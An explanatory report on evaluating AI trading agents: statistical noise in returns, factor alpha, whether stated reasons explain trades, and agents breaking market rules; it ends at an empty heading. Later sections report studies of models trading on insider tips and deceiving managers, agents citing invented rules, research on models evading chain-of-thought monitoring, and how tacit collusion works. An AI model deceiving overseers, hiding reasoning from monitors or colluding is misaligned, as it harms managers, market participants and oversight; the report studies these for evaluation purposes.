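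## How much does a trading result say about an agent's competence?

Over a few weeks or months, luck affects returns far more than skill does, so a profit is weak evidence of skill. Researchers can learn more from the same trades by subtracting the returns that came from the market and from investment styles, and by comparing each decision with a random one. The benchmarks that do this have found no clear stock-picking skill, though skill is unusually hard to show in a market.

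### How long skill takes to show

If a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, its expected t-statistic takes 16 years to reach the usual threshold of 2 (0.5 × √16 = 2). Even then, the measured value will fall below 2 about half the time, and a researcher using that threshold will miss the skill.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the average t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of exceeding 2 |
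|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Using daily instead of yearly returns doesn't help. It gives about 252 times as many observations, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of about √252, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the yearly one by the same factor.

Over the 17 days of the first Alpha Arena contest, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would have had about a 54% chance of beating cash, compared with 50% for a worthless one. Short tests can also support opposite conclusions. Ren and colleagues report that in the first version of the StockBench benchmark, most models failed to beat a buy-and-hold portfolio. In the revised version, most models beat it, but the portfolio had returned only 0.4%.

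### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, uses a regression to separate exposure from skill. It regresses an agent's daily returns above Treasury bills on four factors, each the difference between two returns. The market factor is the S&P 500 fund's return minus that of Treasury bills. The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund, and the growth factor is the Nasdaq-100's return minus that of the same fund. The momentum factor is the return of the top third of the 56 stocks, ranked by past returns, minus the return of the bottom third. The regression's slopes are the agent's exposures, and the intercept is its alpha, the part of its average daily return that the factors don't explain.

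For example, suppose an agent earned 10% more than Treasury bills in a year:

| Factor | Factor's return | Agent's exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 8% | 0.6 | 4.8 points |
| Growth | 6% | 0.3 | 1.8 points |
| Momentum | 5% | 0.2 | 1.0 point |
| Size | −4% | −0.1 | 0.4 points |
| Alpha | – | – | 2.0 points |

The exposures account for 80% of this return. Across Wang's 91 runs of six models, they accounted for a median of 78% of the sum of the parts' absolute values.

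The standard error of alpha in these runs was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so a seemingly useful alpha of 2% would have a 95% interval from −12% to +16%. An alpha would have to be about 14% to be significant, and none of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average over all runs, which is a stronger test, was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This makes a large average edge unlikely, but the runs cover only three periods in one market, so they contain much less information than 91 separate years would.

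The regression also assumes that exposures stay constant during a run, so badly timed moves in and out of the market can show up in alpha. This probably matters most for 2020. The agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% when it hit bottom on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. But this was a single crash, and selling would have looked wise if prices had kept falling.

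A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. But Wang tested five simple rules, and the other four trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026, so some of the trend-following rule's lead comes from choosing the best rule after seeing the results. That rule also lost 5.9% in 2022, when five of the six models did better on average.

Wang's results are also too noisy to rank most of the models. When two runs of the same model differed only in the seed, their returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 test were 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna earned 1.5% in one blind run of 2026 and 16.1% in another with the same seed. Wang made small changes to the code between the two runs, and the model can also answer differently with the same seed, because the seed only sets the aliases that hide the stocks' names. Claude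 Sonnet 4.6, which came first, had only one blind run.

### Comparing decisions with random ones

A year of trading produces one return but often more than a hundred decisions. Wang scores them as follows:

1. Measure the stock's return over the next five trading days, starting from the open at which the order filled, and subtract the S&P 500 fund's return. For a sale, reverse the sign.
2. Swap the stock for a random other stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade.
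3. Do this 1,000 times for every decision, and find where the run's real average ranks among the random versions.

The random versions matter because the list contains only companies that are large today, so almost any purchase from it looks good. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks the agents had bought were ahead of the index by 1.01%, but those they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%.

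A run without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and Wang's runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Luck alone would put four or five in each group. The stocks that agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days (t = 2.2), which suggests the agents sold too early.

This comparison doesn't measure an agent's skill at choosing sectors. Wang checked for that skill by replacing every holding in the agents' portfolios with random stocks. The agents' average percentile was 48 against stocks from the same sector and 55 against stocks from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped slightly.

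Another sign of skill is that good results last, as they did for the best day traders in Taiwan. Barton and colleagues found no such pattern among the agents on DXAP, where the correlation between agents' ranks in one period and the next was 0.018.

### KTD-Fin: ten models in the Chinese market

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Chinese stocks. In its benchmark, KTD-Fin, ten models traded CSI 300 stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. The models saw prices and trading volumes but no news, so they couldn't use their ability to interpret text.

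Zhu and colleagues calculate each agent's selection alpha from the stocks it held. For each day, they compare returns across all the stocks to estimate how much return came from the market and from each of nine investment styles. The rest of a stock's return is specific to that stock, and an agent's selection alpha is the sum of these stock-specific returns, weighted by its holdings. Because the calculation uses each day's holdings, moving in and out of the market doesn't count as stock picking.

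| Model | Total return | Market part | Style part | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
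| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The total returns are medians over several runs and the three parts, in percentage points, are averages, so the rows don't add up exactly.

Five models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and its 0.2 points over more than two years is too small to be meaningful. Random picks would have scored near zero, so the bottom four did much worse than chance. Those four also traded the most, though this doesn't prove that frequent trading caused their losses.

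Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on Chinese share data up to 2022. One, SFM, earned 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%, while Qwen earned about the same with a drawdown of 24.5%. Others, including a simple linear model, trailed the index. A specialised program can therefore do at least as well as a large language model when the only inputs are numbers.

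### The same 416 scenarios for every model

Live results are hard to compare when agents face different situations. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded scenarios from seven days of DXAP with three leading models. They scored each choice by its regret, which is how much less it would have earned than the best possible action in hindsight, and limited the effect of extreme cases. Average regret ranged only from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points across the models, and no model was significantly better than another.

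When the models had to choose a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeats far less often than the two Qwen models did. It was also about 25 times as expensive as Qwen3.7-Plus, at $203.61 for the whole replay compared with $8.25. But a model can be consistent without being accurate. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 4,700 repeated runs of financial tasks, in which small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

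If none of the three models can predict short-term prices, they should nearly tie, because most of the regret then comes from price moves that nobody could foresee. Their forced choices also ranked close to the 50th percentile of the available options. The replay is therefore good evidence that switching between these models wouldn't have improved DXAP's trades that week, but poor evidence that they are equally capable in general.

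### What does failure to beat the market prove?

An agent can understand a company perfectly and still have no alpha. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) sets out the classic argument that prices already reflect the available information because traders compete to use it. If a stock trades at $100 and public news implies that it is worth $103, traders who understand the news keep buying until the price reaches about $103. An agent that reads the news after that may understand it just as well, but it pays $103 and earns only the normal return for the risk.

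Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz replied in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this can't be completely true. Research costs money, and if prices always reflected all available information, nobody could recover that cost. Everyone would stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting it. They concluded that prices must leave just enough profit to pay for the research. If studying a group of stocks costs $1 million a year, traders will enter until each can expect to make roughly $1 million a year from it, before subtracting the cost of the research.

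Trading profit depends both on how well an agent understands the world and on how it compares with its competitors. An agent that reads the same public news as thousands of other programs may make no more than they do, even if it interprets the news very well. If cheap language models make that analysis nearly free, it should become even less profitable.

A lack of alpha is strong evidence against advertising that promises to beat the market, but only weak evidence against an agent's general ability. But an agent can avoid excessive fees and use less leverage on volatile assets without predicting prices, and DXAP's agents did badly at both.

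### Models can find signals in text

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that models understand financial news. The researchers had GPT-4 label headlines about US companies as good, bad or neutral, using news from October 2021 to December 2023 so that the model couldn't have seen the outcomes in training. A portfolio that bought stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news earned 0.38% a day before costs. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.28, compared with 1.79 when GPT-3.5 did the labelling.

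Most of that profit would be hard to collect. Bets against stocks earned 29 bp a day, while purchases earned only 9 bp. The predictions also worked best for smaller companies, which are more expensive to trade. The cumulative return was over 650% without trading costs, but a little over 150% if each round trip cost 10 bp. According to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a later version of the paper found the strategy unprofitable at 20 bp.

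The signal's Sharpe ratio also fell over time, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 2.33 in 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that wider use of language models may have contributed, although we can't identify the cause from one decline. In their theoretical model, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, prices become more informative as more investors use AI, but some predictability remains because trading is costly.

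*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tested models on news about large US companies from January to July 2026, with an analysis plan fixed before its authors saw the results. Three commercial models read the news at 09:15, before the market opened. Their readings correlated at about 0.075 with the stocks' overnight moves and about zero with the moves after the open. The models had understood the news, but opening prices already reflected it. These models were released after the test period, so memory of what happened could have helped them, but an open model that rarely recognised the disguised companies showed the same pattern.

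Wang found a small signal in large stocks as well. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines correlated at 0.021 with the next day's returns from the open (t = 2.5). To trade on it, an investor would have had to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points per side would have wiped out the gain.

Results have been better where prices adjust more slowly. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) linked news to 3,452 US companies and tested its models on news published after the training cutoff of the Llama 3 family. Llama 3 made the strongest predictions, and the models' signals were most valuable where market frictions kept prices from adjusting immediately. A model could therefore have an edge in small companies but not in the ones that Wang tested. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025)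 also reproduced Lopez-Lira and Tang's main result with Llama 3.3 70B, but its main test used years that the model's training data could have covered.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the most impressive live result. Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, a language model searched the web and scored each of about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring companies gained about 50%, while the index gained 26%. The portfolio's alpha was 18.4 basis points a day, and estimated trading costs were less than a tenth of that.

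With a t-statistic of 2.46, the 95% interval for that alpha runs from about 4 to 33 bp a day, or roughly 9% to 83% a year without compounding. The alpha shrank quickly beyond the top 20, and the lowest-ranked stocks did no worse than the market. This result looks more like skill than any contest result does, but it comes from nine months of one live test. It would also no longer be significant if Chen and Pu had chosen the cutoff of 20 from several options after seeing the returns.

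### What the agents did well

Wang's agents were much better at following rules than at picking stocks. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds, and Wang added a rule to its prompt to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of the account in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. If the rule had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

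The maximum drawdown also fell by 9.4 points, but the return did not measurably change. The rule had a large effect on something the agent controls directly, so six pairs were enough to show that the agent obeyed it. The agent's returns depended much more on the market. Rules don't always work so well. In *LiveMACE*, the agents broke position limits because of arithmetic mistakes.

This kind of reliability can be useful to someone who already has a sound strategy, but a good return may then be due to the person who wrote the rules rather than the agent.

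### Trading compared with other tests

Forecasting tests provide more evidence in less time than trading tests, because a model can answer hundreds of questions about unrelated events. 400 independent yes-or-no questions are enough to measure accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Researchers can also check whether events that a model calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues report that every model tested on KalshiBench, which uses prediction-market questions, was overconfident, and that only one beat a forecast based on how often such events usually happen. But forecasting tests don't require a model to manage an account or deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

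Simulated businesses do test this. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine business over a long simulated period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Sensible management makes money because no crowd of expert rivals competes the profit away. In the original results, the better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed after mistakes such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery schedule. However, the designers decide which behaviour is profitable, so success may not carry over to a real business.

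AlphaForgeBench (Zhang et al.) removes a different source of noise by grading the strategy code a model writes instead of the orders it places. The same code always gets the same score, but the test leaves out the weeks of repeated decisions that make trading demanding.

Profit is therefore a poor measure of general competence. *AI-Trader* (Ren et al.) also reports that general ability did not translate into trading skill. A trading record is more useful as a test of reliability, because it shows whether an agent stays within its limits, sizes its positions sensibly and keeps track of what it owns over thousands of decisions.

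### Which models have researchers tested?

Wang tested small and mid-size models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. KTD-Fin included several leading models of spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the June replay included Claude Fable 5. None of the three tests included the largest general-purpose models released in autumn 2026. Those models may trade better, but if other traders use them too, better reading alone may not bring higher profits.

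### The minimum evidence for a claim of skill

Someone who claims that an agent has trading skill should be able to show at least the following:

- **Clean results:** live trades, or a backtest on dates after the model's training cutoff, at prices the agent could really have obtained and with all costs included.
- **Alpha with its uncertainty:** the return left after market and style exposures, a confidence interval, and the average share of the account in stocks.
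- **Better than simple alternatives:** a comparison with an index fund, a simple trading rule chosen in advance, and random stocks from the same sectors on the same days.
- **Repeated runs:** enough seeds to show how far apart identical agents end up. On DXAP, agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gap between two prompts there would mean nothing.
- **Honest counting:** the number of models, prompts and strategies the developer tried, and error estimates that treat trades on the same day as related. Barton and colleagues found that treating every position as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.
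- **Enough time:** at the stricter t-statistic threshold of 3 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommend, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about 2.3 years on average, and one with a ratio of 1 needs nine.

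## Do an agent's stated reasons explain its trades?

Almost every trading agent writes a reason for its order. Suppose an agent buys a stock at $100 "because the company beat earnings estimates" and sells it a week later at $105. The company may have missed its estimates. It may have beaten them, but the agent would have bought anyway because the price was rising. Or the news may have prompted the purchase, but the price already reflected it. The $5 profit is consistent with all three possibilities, and a $5 loss would be consistent with a reason that was true, caused the trade and was sensible. To find out whether the agent understands what it is doing, an evaluator therefore has to check the fact, test whether it caused the trade, and judge separately whether it was worth acting on.

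### Invented facts and deleted instructions

The facts in an agent's stated reasons are the easiest part to check, and agents often get them wrong. In tests before DX Terminal Pro opened, Barton and colleagues found that agents cited nonexistent rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A", in 57% of sell decisions. Agents could see their own earlier decisions and seem to have treated them as precedents. The developers removed law-like wording from the prompt, told agents that past decisions were only context, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. After these changes, the share fell to 3%.

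Fabrication continued once real money was involved. In their later study of both fleets, Barton and colleagues report that it affected 13.3% of trades at the start of the live event and 6.1% three weeks later. Among decisions not to trade, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. The prompt did not change during those weeks, so something else caused the decline among trades, but the study doesn't identify it.

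Some agents on DXAP, the second system, reported income from funding payments, although its simulator never paid any. Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had already been deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. DXAP agents keep notes between turns, and the old strategy presumably remained in those notes. The stated reason probably did drive this agent's trades. A reviewer who only compared its reasoning with its orders would have found them consistent and missed that the strategy had been deleted.

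About two-thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were meant to condense the agents' notes, but 40% of these made the file longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often earned less (a correlation of −0.20), though agents that are losing money may have more to write about.

### Taking away the news

Wang ran the most direct test of whether a commonly stated reason explains agents' trades. In the ordinary runs, agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Wang repeated 18 of these runs without headlines, covering two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash), three market periods and three seeds. In another 18 runs, Wang gave each stock with news the headlines of a different company. The table shows how the results differed from the ordinary runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

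| Change to the prompt | Total return, percentage points | Five-day return per decision relative to the S&P 500 fund, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

All four intervals include zero, so the news added no value that Wang could measure. The intervals for total return are too wide to rule out a real benefit of two or three points. The per-decision figures are more precise and, if anything, suggest that the news hurt performance.

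The agents may have acted on the news they cited without earning anything from it. The experiment compares returns, so it can't establish that they ignored the news and mentioned it only for show. Wang's other evidence suggests that good news did cause some purchases, but was a poor reason for them. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with better news scores, even after accounting for the other data in the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in the news score raised the chance of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, from a base rate of 3%. But the score's rank correlation with the stock's return over the next five days, relative to the index, was only 0.004.

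A smaller experiment also suggests that news changes what agents do. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) added real news to one agent's inputs in a one-month backtest, and its largest holding rose from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 43%.

Headlines may have helped Wang's agents limit risk. Without them, the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger (interval 0.2 to 1.5). But that was the only one of seven risk measures to show a clear difference, so it could be due to chance.

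### Causes that agents leave out

An agent can also cite accurate market data but leave out something that changed its decision. Barton and colleagues tested this by rebuilding live trading scenarios and rotating the tokens' names while keeping the market statistics the same. They report that across 18,560 model calls and 383 names, agents chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. Because the same data appeared under different names, the names must have caused the difference. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

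A trader could defend this preference, since a memecoin with a funny animal name may well attract more buyers, but the agents didn't give that reason.

Ren and colleagues describe a similar result on financial classification tasks, where models' accounts of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers. They also warn that when a model is tuned by reinforcement learning on trading rewards, the reward shapes its reasoning text as well as its trades, so the text may contain whatever tended to accompany profitable orders.

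In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, agents whose written plans expressed an intention to buy were much more likely to submit buy orders, with t-statistics above 37. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning drives trading, but the same correlation would appear if the model had settled on a purchase before writing its plan.

### True statements that change nothing

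An agent can state a correct calculation without using it to decide its trade. DXAP's agents took positions of the same size whether or not they stated how far the price was from liquidation. They stated this distance for 45% of new positions. Barton and colleagues report that 5.8% of those positions were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the rest. At those rates, about four in five liquidations happened to positions for which the agent had stated the distance. A user who read the log might have found a stated distance reassuring, even though the positions that had one were riskier.

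Reasons can also be sensible one at a time and bad in combination. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured pairs of stocks that move closely together, and justified them with a separate case for each company. Suppose two chipmakers each have a volatility of 30% a year, and the agent puts half its money in each. The volatility of the pair is:

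30% × √((1 + correlation) / 2)

Suppose a portfolio is split equally between two stocks, each with a volatility of 30%. If the stocks were uncorrelated, the portfolio's volatility would be about 21%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 29%, so adding the second stock reduces volatility by almost nothing. Even an accurate story about each company would not reveal this.

### How sure is the agent?

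Many agents state their confidence along with their reason for a trade, and that confidence often determines the size of the position. Ren and colleagues report that the models tested on KalshiBench became even more overconfident with additional reasoning. In Alpha Arena, stated confidence did not track performance.

Overconfidence can make an agent lose money on favorable bets if it stakes more when it is more confident. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the stake that makes an account grow fastest over many bets, recommends staking 2p − 1 of the account on an even-money bet with a probability p of winning. An agent that believes it is right 90% of the time would therefore stake 80%. If it is really right 60% of the time, it should stake 20%, and its account would then grow by about 2% per bet over a long run. With the 80% stake, its account would shrink by about 25% per bet.

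Few trades risk the whole stake like this, although leveraged trades come closer. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much money trading agents lose by sizing positions overconfidently.

### Can written reasoning be trusted in general?

The same question applies to AI systems outside finance. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this method promising but said it misses some misbehaviour. They also warned that it could be fragile, because choices in developing later models might make the chain of thought less informative.

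In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed, which makes it hard for them to hide things in it. But by December, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), had concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

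One of these properties is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

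OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests the trend will continue. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing out their steps, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

Nobody has measured how much a model can work out about a trade without writing out its reasoning, and competition maths is a different kind of task. But choosing between a few stocks from some returns and headlines may not require much written reasoning. If so, a model could decide without using what it writes, and then produce a plausible explanation.

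How faithful an agent's stated reasons need to be depends on their use. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes an explanation only has to let an observer detect particular things, such as whether an action will cause harm, even if it isn't fully faithful to the model's computation. That seems right for a monitor that screens orders for obvious problems, at least when the agent isn't deliberately concealing something. But an auditor who has to establish why a fund lost money on a particular day needs a more faithful explanation.

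### Reconstructing one trade

Ren and colleagues use a hypothetical purchase of Nvidia shares to show what such an auditor would need. On Day 1, a headline that someone has altered to read "NVDA upgraded" enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9, the position loses money and the firm starts a review.

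| The agent's account | Independent record | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade means the shares should rise | The news provider's original feed | It never carried that headline |
| The Day 5 order was within its authority | Log of limits and approvals | The order passed a 3,000-share limit, and the head of the desk approved it |
| It owns 3,000 shares | The broker's statement | It owns 2,800, because only 800 of the last 1,000 were bought |
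| It is 90% confident | Results of its earlier calls | Calls made with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |

These records show which statements are true. To find out whether the upgrade caused the Day 5 order, the reviewer has to rerun that decision with the same model version, settings and inputs, then rerun it with only the belief about the upgrade removed from the agent's memory. Deleting the headline from the Day 5 news would prove little, because the agent had stored the belief four days earlier.

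Suppose the agent buys in 18 of 20 reruns with the belief in place. If it buys in only 3 of 20 without the belief, the belief was the main cause of the order. If it still buys in 17 of 20, it would probably have bought anyway, and the explanation is misleading even though the agent held that belief.

The reviewer needs many reruns because a model doesn't always make the same decision when given the same inputs. In the replay experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. At 70% agreement, a single rerun would differ from the original three times in ten even if the reviewer changed nothing. Vendors also update their models without notice, so a rerun months later may use a different model.

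Replay can also miss a cause. If either the upgrade or a rising share price would have been enough for the agent to buy, removing just one of them changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The reviewer would have to remove them separately and then together. Even a cause that replay clearly identifies may be a bad reason to trade, and the reviewer can learn that only from the results of many similar trades.

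Ren and colleagues list five things that a record must contain before anyone can reconstruct a decision:

- the inputs, with the times at which they became available
- the agent's reasoning
- a link between each order and the intention behind it
- the model's version and configuration
- any human approval or intervention

None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed records all five, and the closest record three. Alpha Arena, for example, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link to each order. Ren and colleagues describe their coding of the studies as provisional. It covers only published research, and trading firms may keep better records of their private systems, but no supervisor yet prescribes a format for these records.

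DX Terminal Pro's logs seem to include nearly everything on the list. For each decision, Barton and colleagues kept the complete prompt, the reasoning, the order, the result of the automatic checks and the final transaction, and they used one fixed model throughout. Outsiders can verify users' settings and the transactions on a public blockchain, but they have to rely on the laboratory for the prompts and reasoning that would explain a trade, because those are in its own files.

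Barton and colleagues no longer rely on their agents' own accounts for important information. In their experiments, they treat an agent's report of its profits as unofficial and rely instead on trades they reconstruct from the logs. They also propose a ledger that would record, for each order, exactly what the agent saw and which versions of the prompt and settings were in force.

### Human traders rationalise too

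People also invent reasons after the fact. A trader who sells a winning share to enjoy the gain may sincerely say that the company's prospects have worsened, and brokerage records can't show the real motive. Investment firms already tolerate this fault in people, so it would be odd to reject trading agents for it.

Agents are in some ways easier to examine than people. A firm that keeps the right records can rerun an agent's decision with one headline removed, as often as it likes, which it can't do with a person. It can also see everything the agent was shown, while a person may have heard something the firm doesn't know about.

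Other differences make an agent's explanations riskier to rely on than a person's. All 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro ran on the same model with the same prompt template, so a single flaw could affect trades across all of them, whereas a person's bad habit affects only their own trades. In the pre-launch tests, the invented rules appeared in more than half of the sell decisions because of wording that every agent shared. A manager can also question a human trader, compare the answer with what colleagues remember, and hold the trader personally responsible, while questioning an agent mostly produces more text of the same kind.

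Firms don't rely on human traders' explanations alone either. They compare their books with the broker's records every day. Ren and colleagues found no study that had made this comparison for a trading agent and deliberately introduced errors to test whether it would catch them.

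## Will a profit-seeking agent break market rules without being told to?

In simulations, agents have traded on inside information, held back from competing with one another and misled other traders, all without being told to. There is much less evidence from real markets. Most of the false reasons that trading agents give for their trades don't conceal wrongdoing, but an agent that has broken a rule to make money has something to conceal.

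### An inside tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader under pressure to perform. The model received a non-public tip about a company, and its prompt suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. The model then had to explain its trading decision to its manager.

Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 traded on the insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason. The strongest instruction not to trade illegally reduced the rate to just above zero. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same.

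In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The public recommendation was to hold the stock, while the tip was that a merger was imminent. No prompt included an instruction to use the tip or to hide it. Single agents completed 14,000 runs under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. The researchers also tested teams in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager.

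| Share of all runs | Single agents | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and hid the tip in the report | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Also kept up the deception when the manager asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Agents that traded on the tip nearly always hid it, whether they worked alone or in a team. Single agents and teams differed mainly in how often they made the trade. Under the most severe pressure, a threat to the organisation's survival, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs and single agents in 41.5%. With ethical instructions, teams under this pressure still acted deceptively in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents.

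The team design may explain part of this gap. The information agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the tip could have looked like a legitimate input to the trading agent.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats from AI, suggests an innocent explanation for GPT-4's behaviour. Most people would take management's disapproval as a reason not to make the trade, but the model may not have made that connection. This explanation is less plausible for some of the newer runs. Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response", and then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted the stock's potential. Written reasoning doesn't always cause what follows, but here it had at least identified the honest answer as a problem.

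Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut the share of runs in which teams traded on the tip from 68% to 37%.

### Current models and ordinary trading rules

The seven models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on leading models from 2026 concerns ordinary trading rules rather than inside information. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents $100,000 of simulated money and 30 decisions over ten simulated days. The prompt stated the rules, such as a ban on short selling or on trading after a large price move, and software rejected any order that broke them.

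| Model | Orders that broke a market rule | Sessions without any orders | Rule-breaking orders in the other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | 14% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | 14% |

The first column counts sessions without orders as having no violations, so GPT-6 Astra did best there mainly because it often didn't trade. The last column excludes those sessions, and there the three models are almost level.

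All three agents had more orders rejected when told to make as much profit as possible than when told to seek good returns within the rules. An aggressive persona had a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a cautious one, although these figures include orders that failed for reasons other than rule-breaking, such as a lack of cash. Telling agents to avoid detection had no consistent effect. Agents given different instructions also faced different price paths, so the instructions may not explain all of these gaps.

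Many of the violations look careless rather than devious. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, past the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell 900 shares, stating that the order complied with every rule. Luo and colleagues built two price jumps of about 15% into each session, so agents encountered this limit more often than they would in normal trading.

### How traders can collude without communicating

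Suppose two traders learn that a stock priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 3,000 shares, the price rises to $106 and each makes $6 a share, or $18,000. The table shows one trader's profit from each combination of orders.

| | The other trader buys 3,000 | The other trader buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys 3,000** | $18,000 | $15,000 |
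| **Buys 4,000** | $20,000 | $16,000 |

If this happens only once, buying 4,000 is better whatever the other trader does, so both buy 4,000 and make $16,000. But suppose the same opportunity comes up every day, and both traders buy 3,000 until the price rises by more than $6, after which they buy 4,000 every day. A trader who buys 4,000 while the other still buys 3,000 gains $2,000 once and loses $2,000 on every later day. Buying 3,000 is worthwhile as long as a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth at least 50 cents today.

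The traders don't need to exchange messages, because each can tell from the price whether the other has held back. Other investors get a less accurate price, since the stock reaches only $106 instead of $108.

### Threats and shared mistakes

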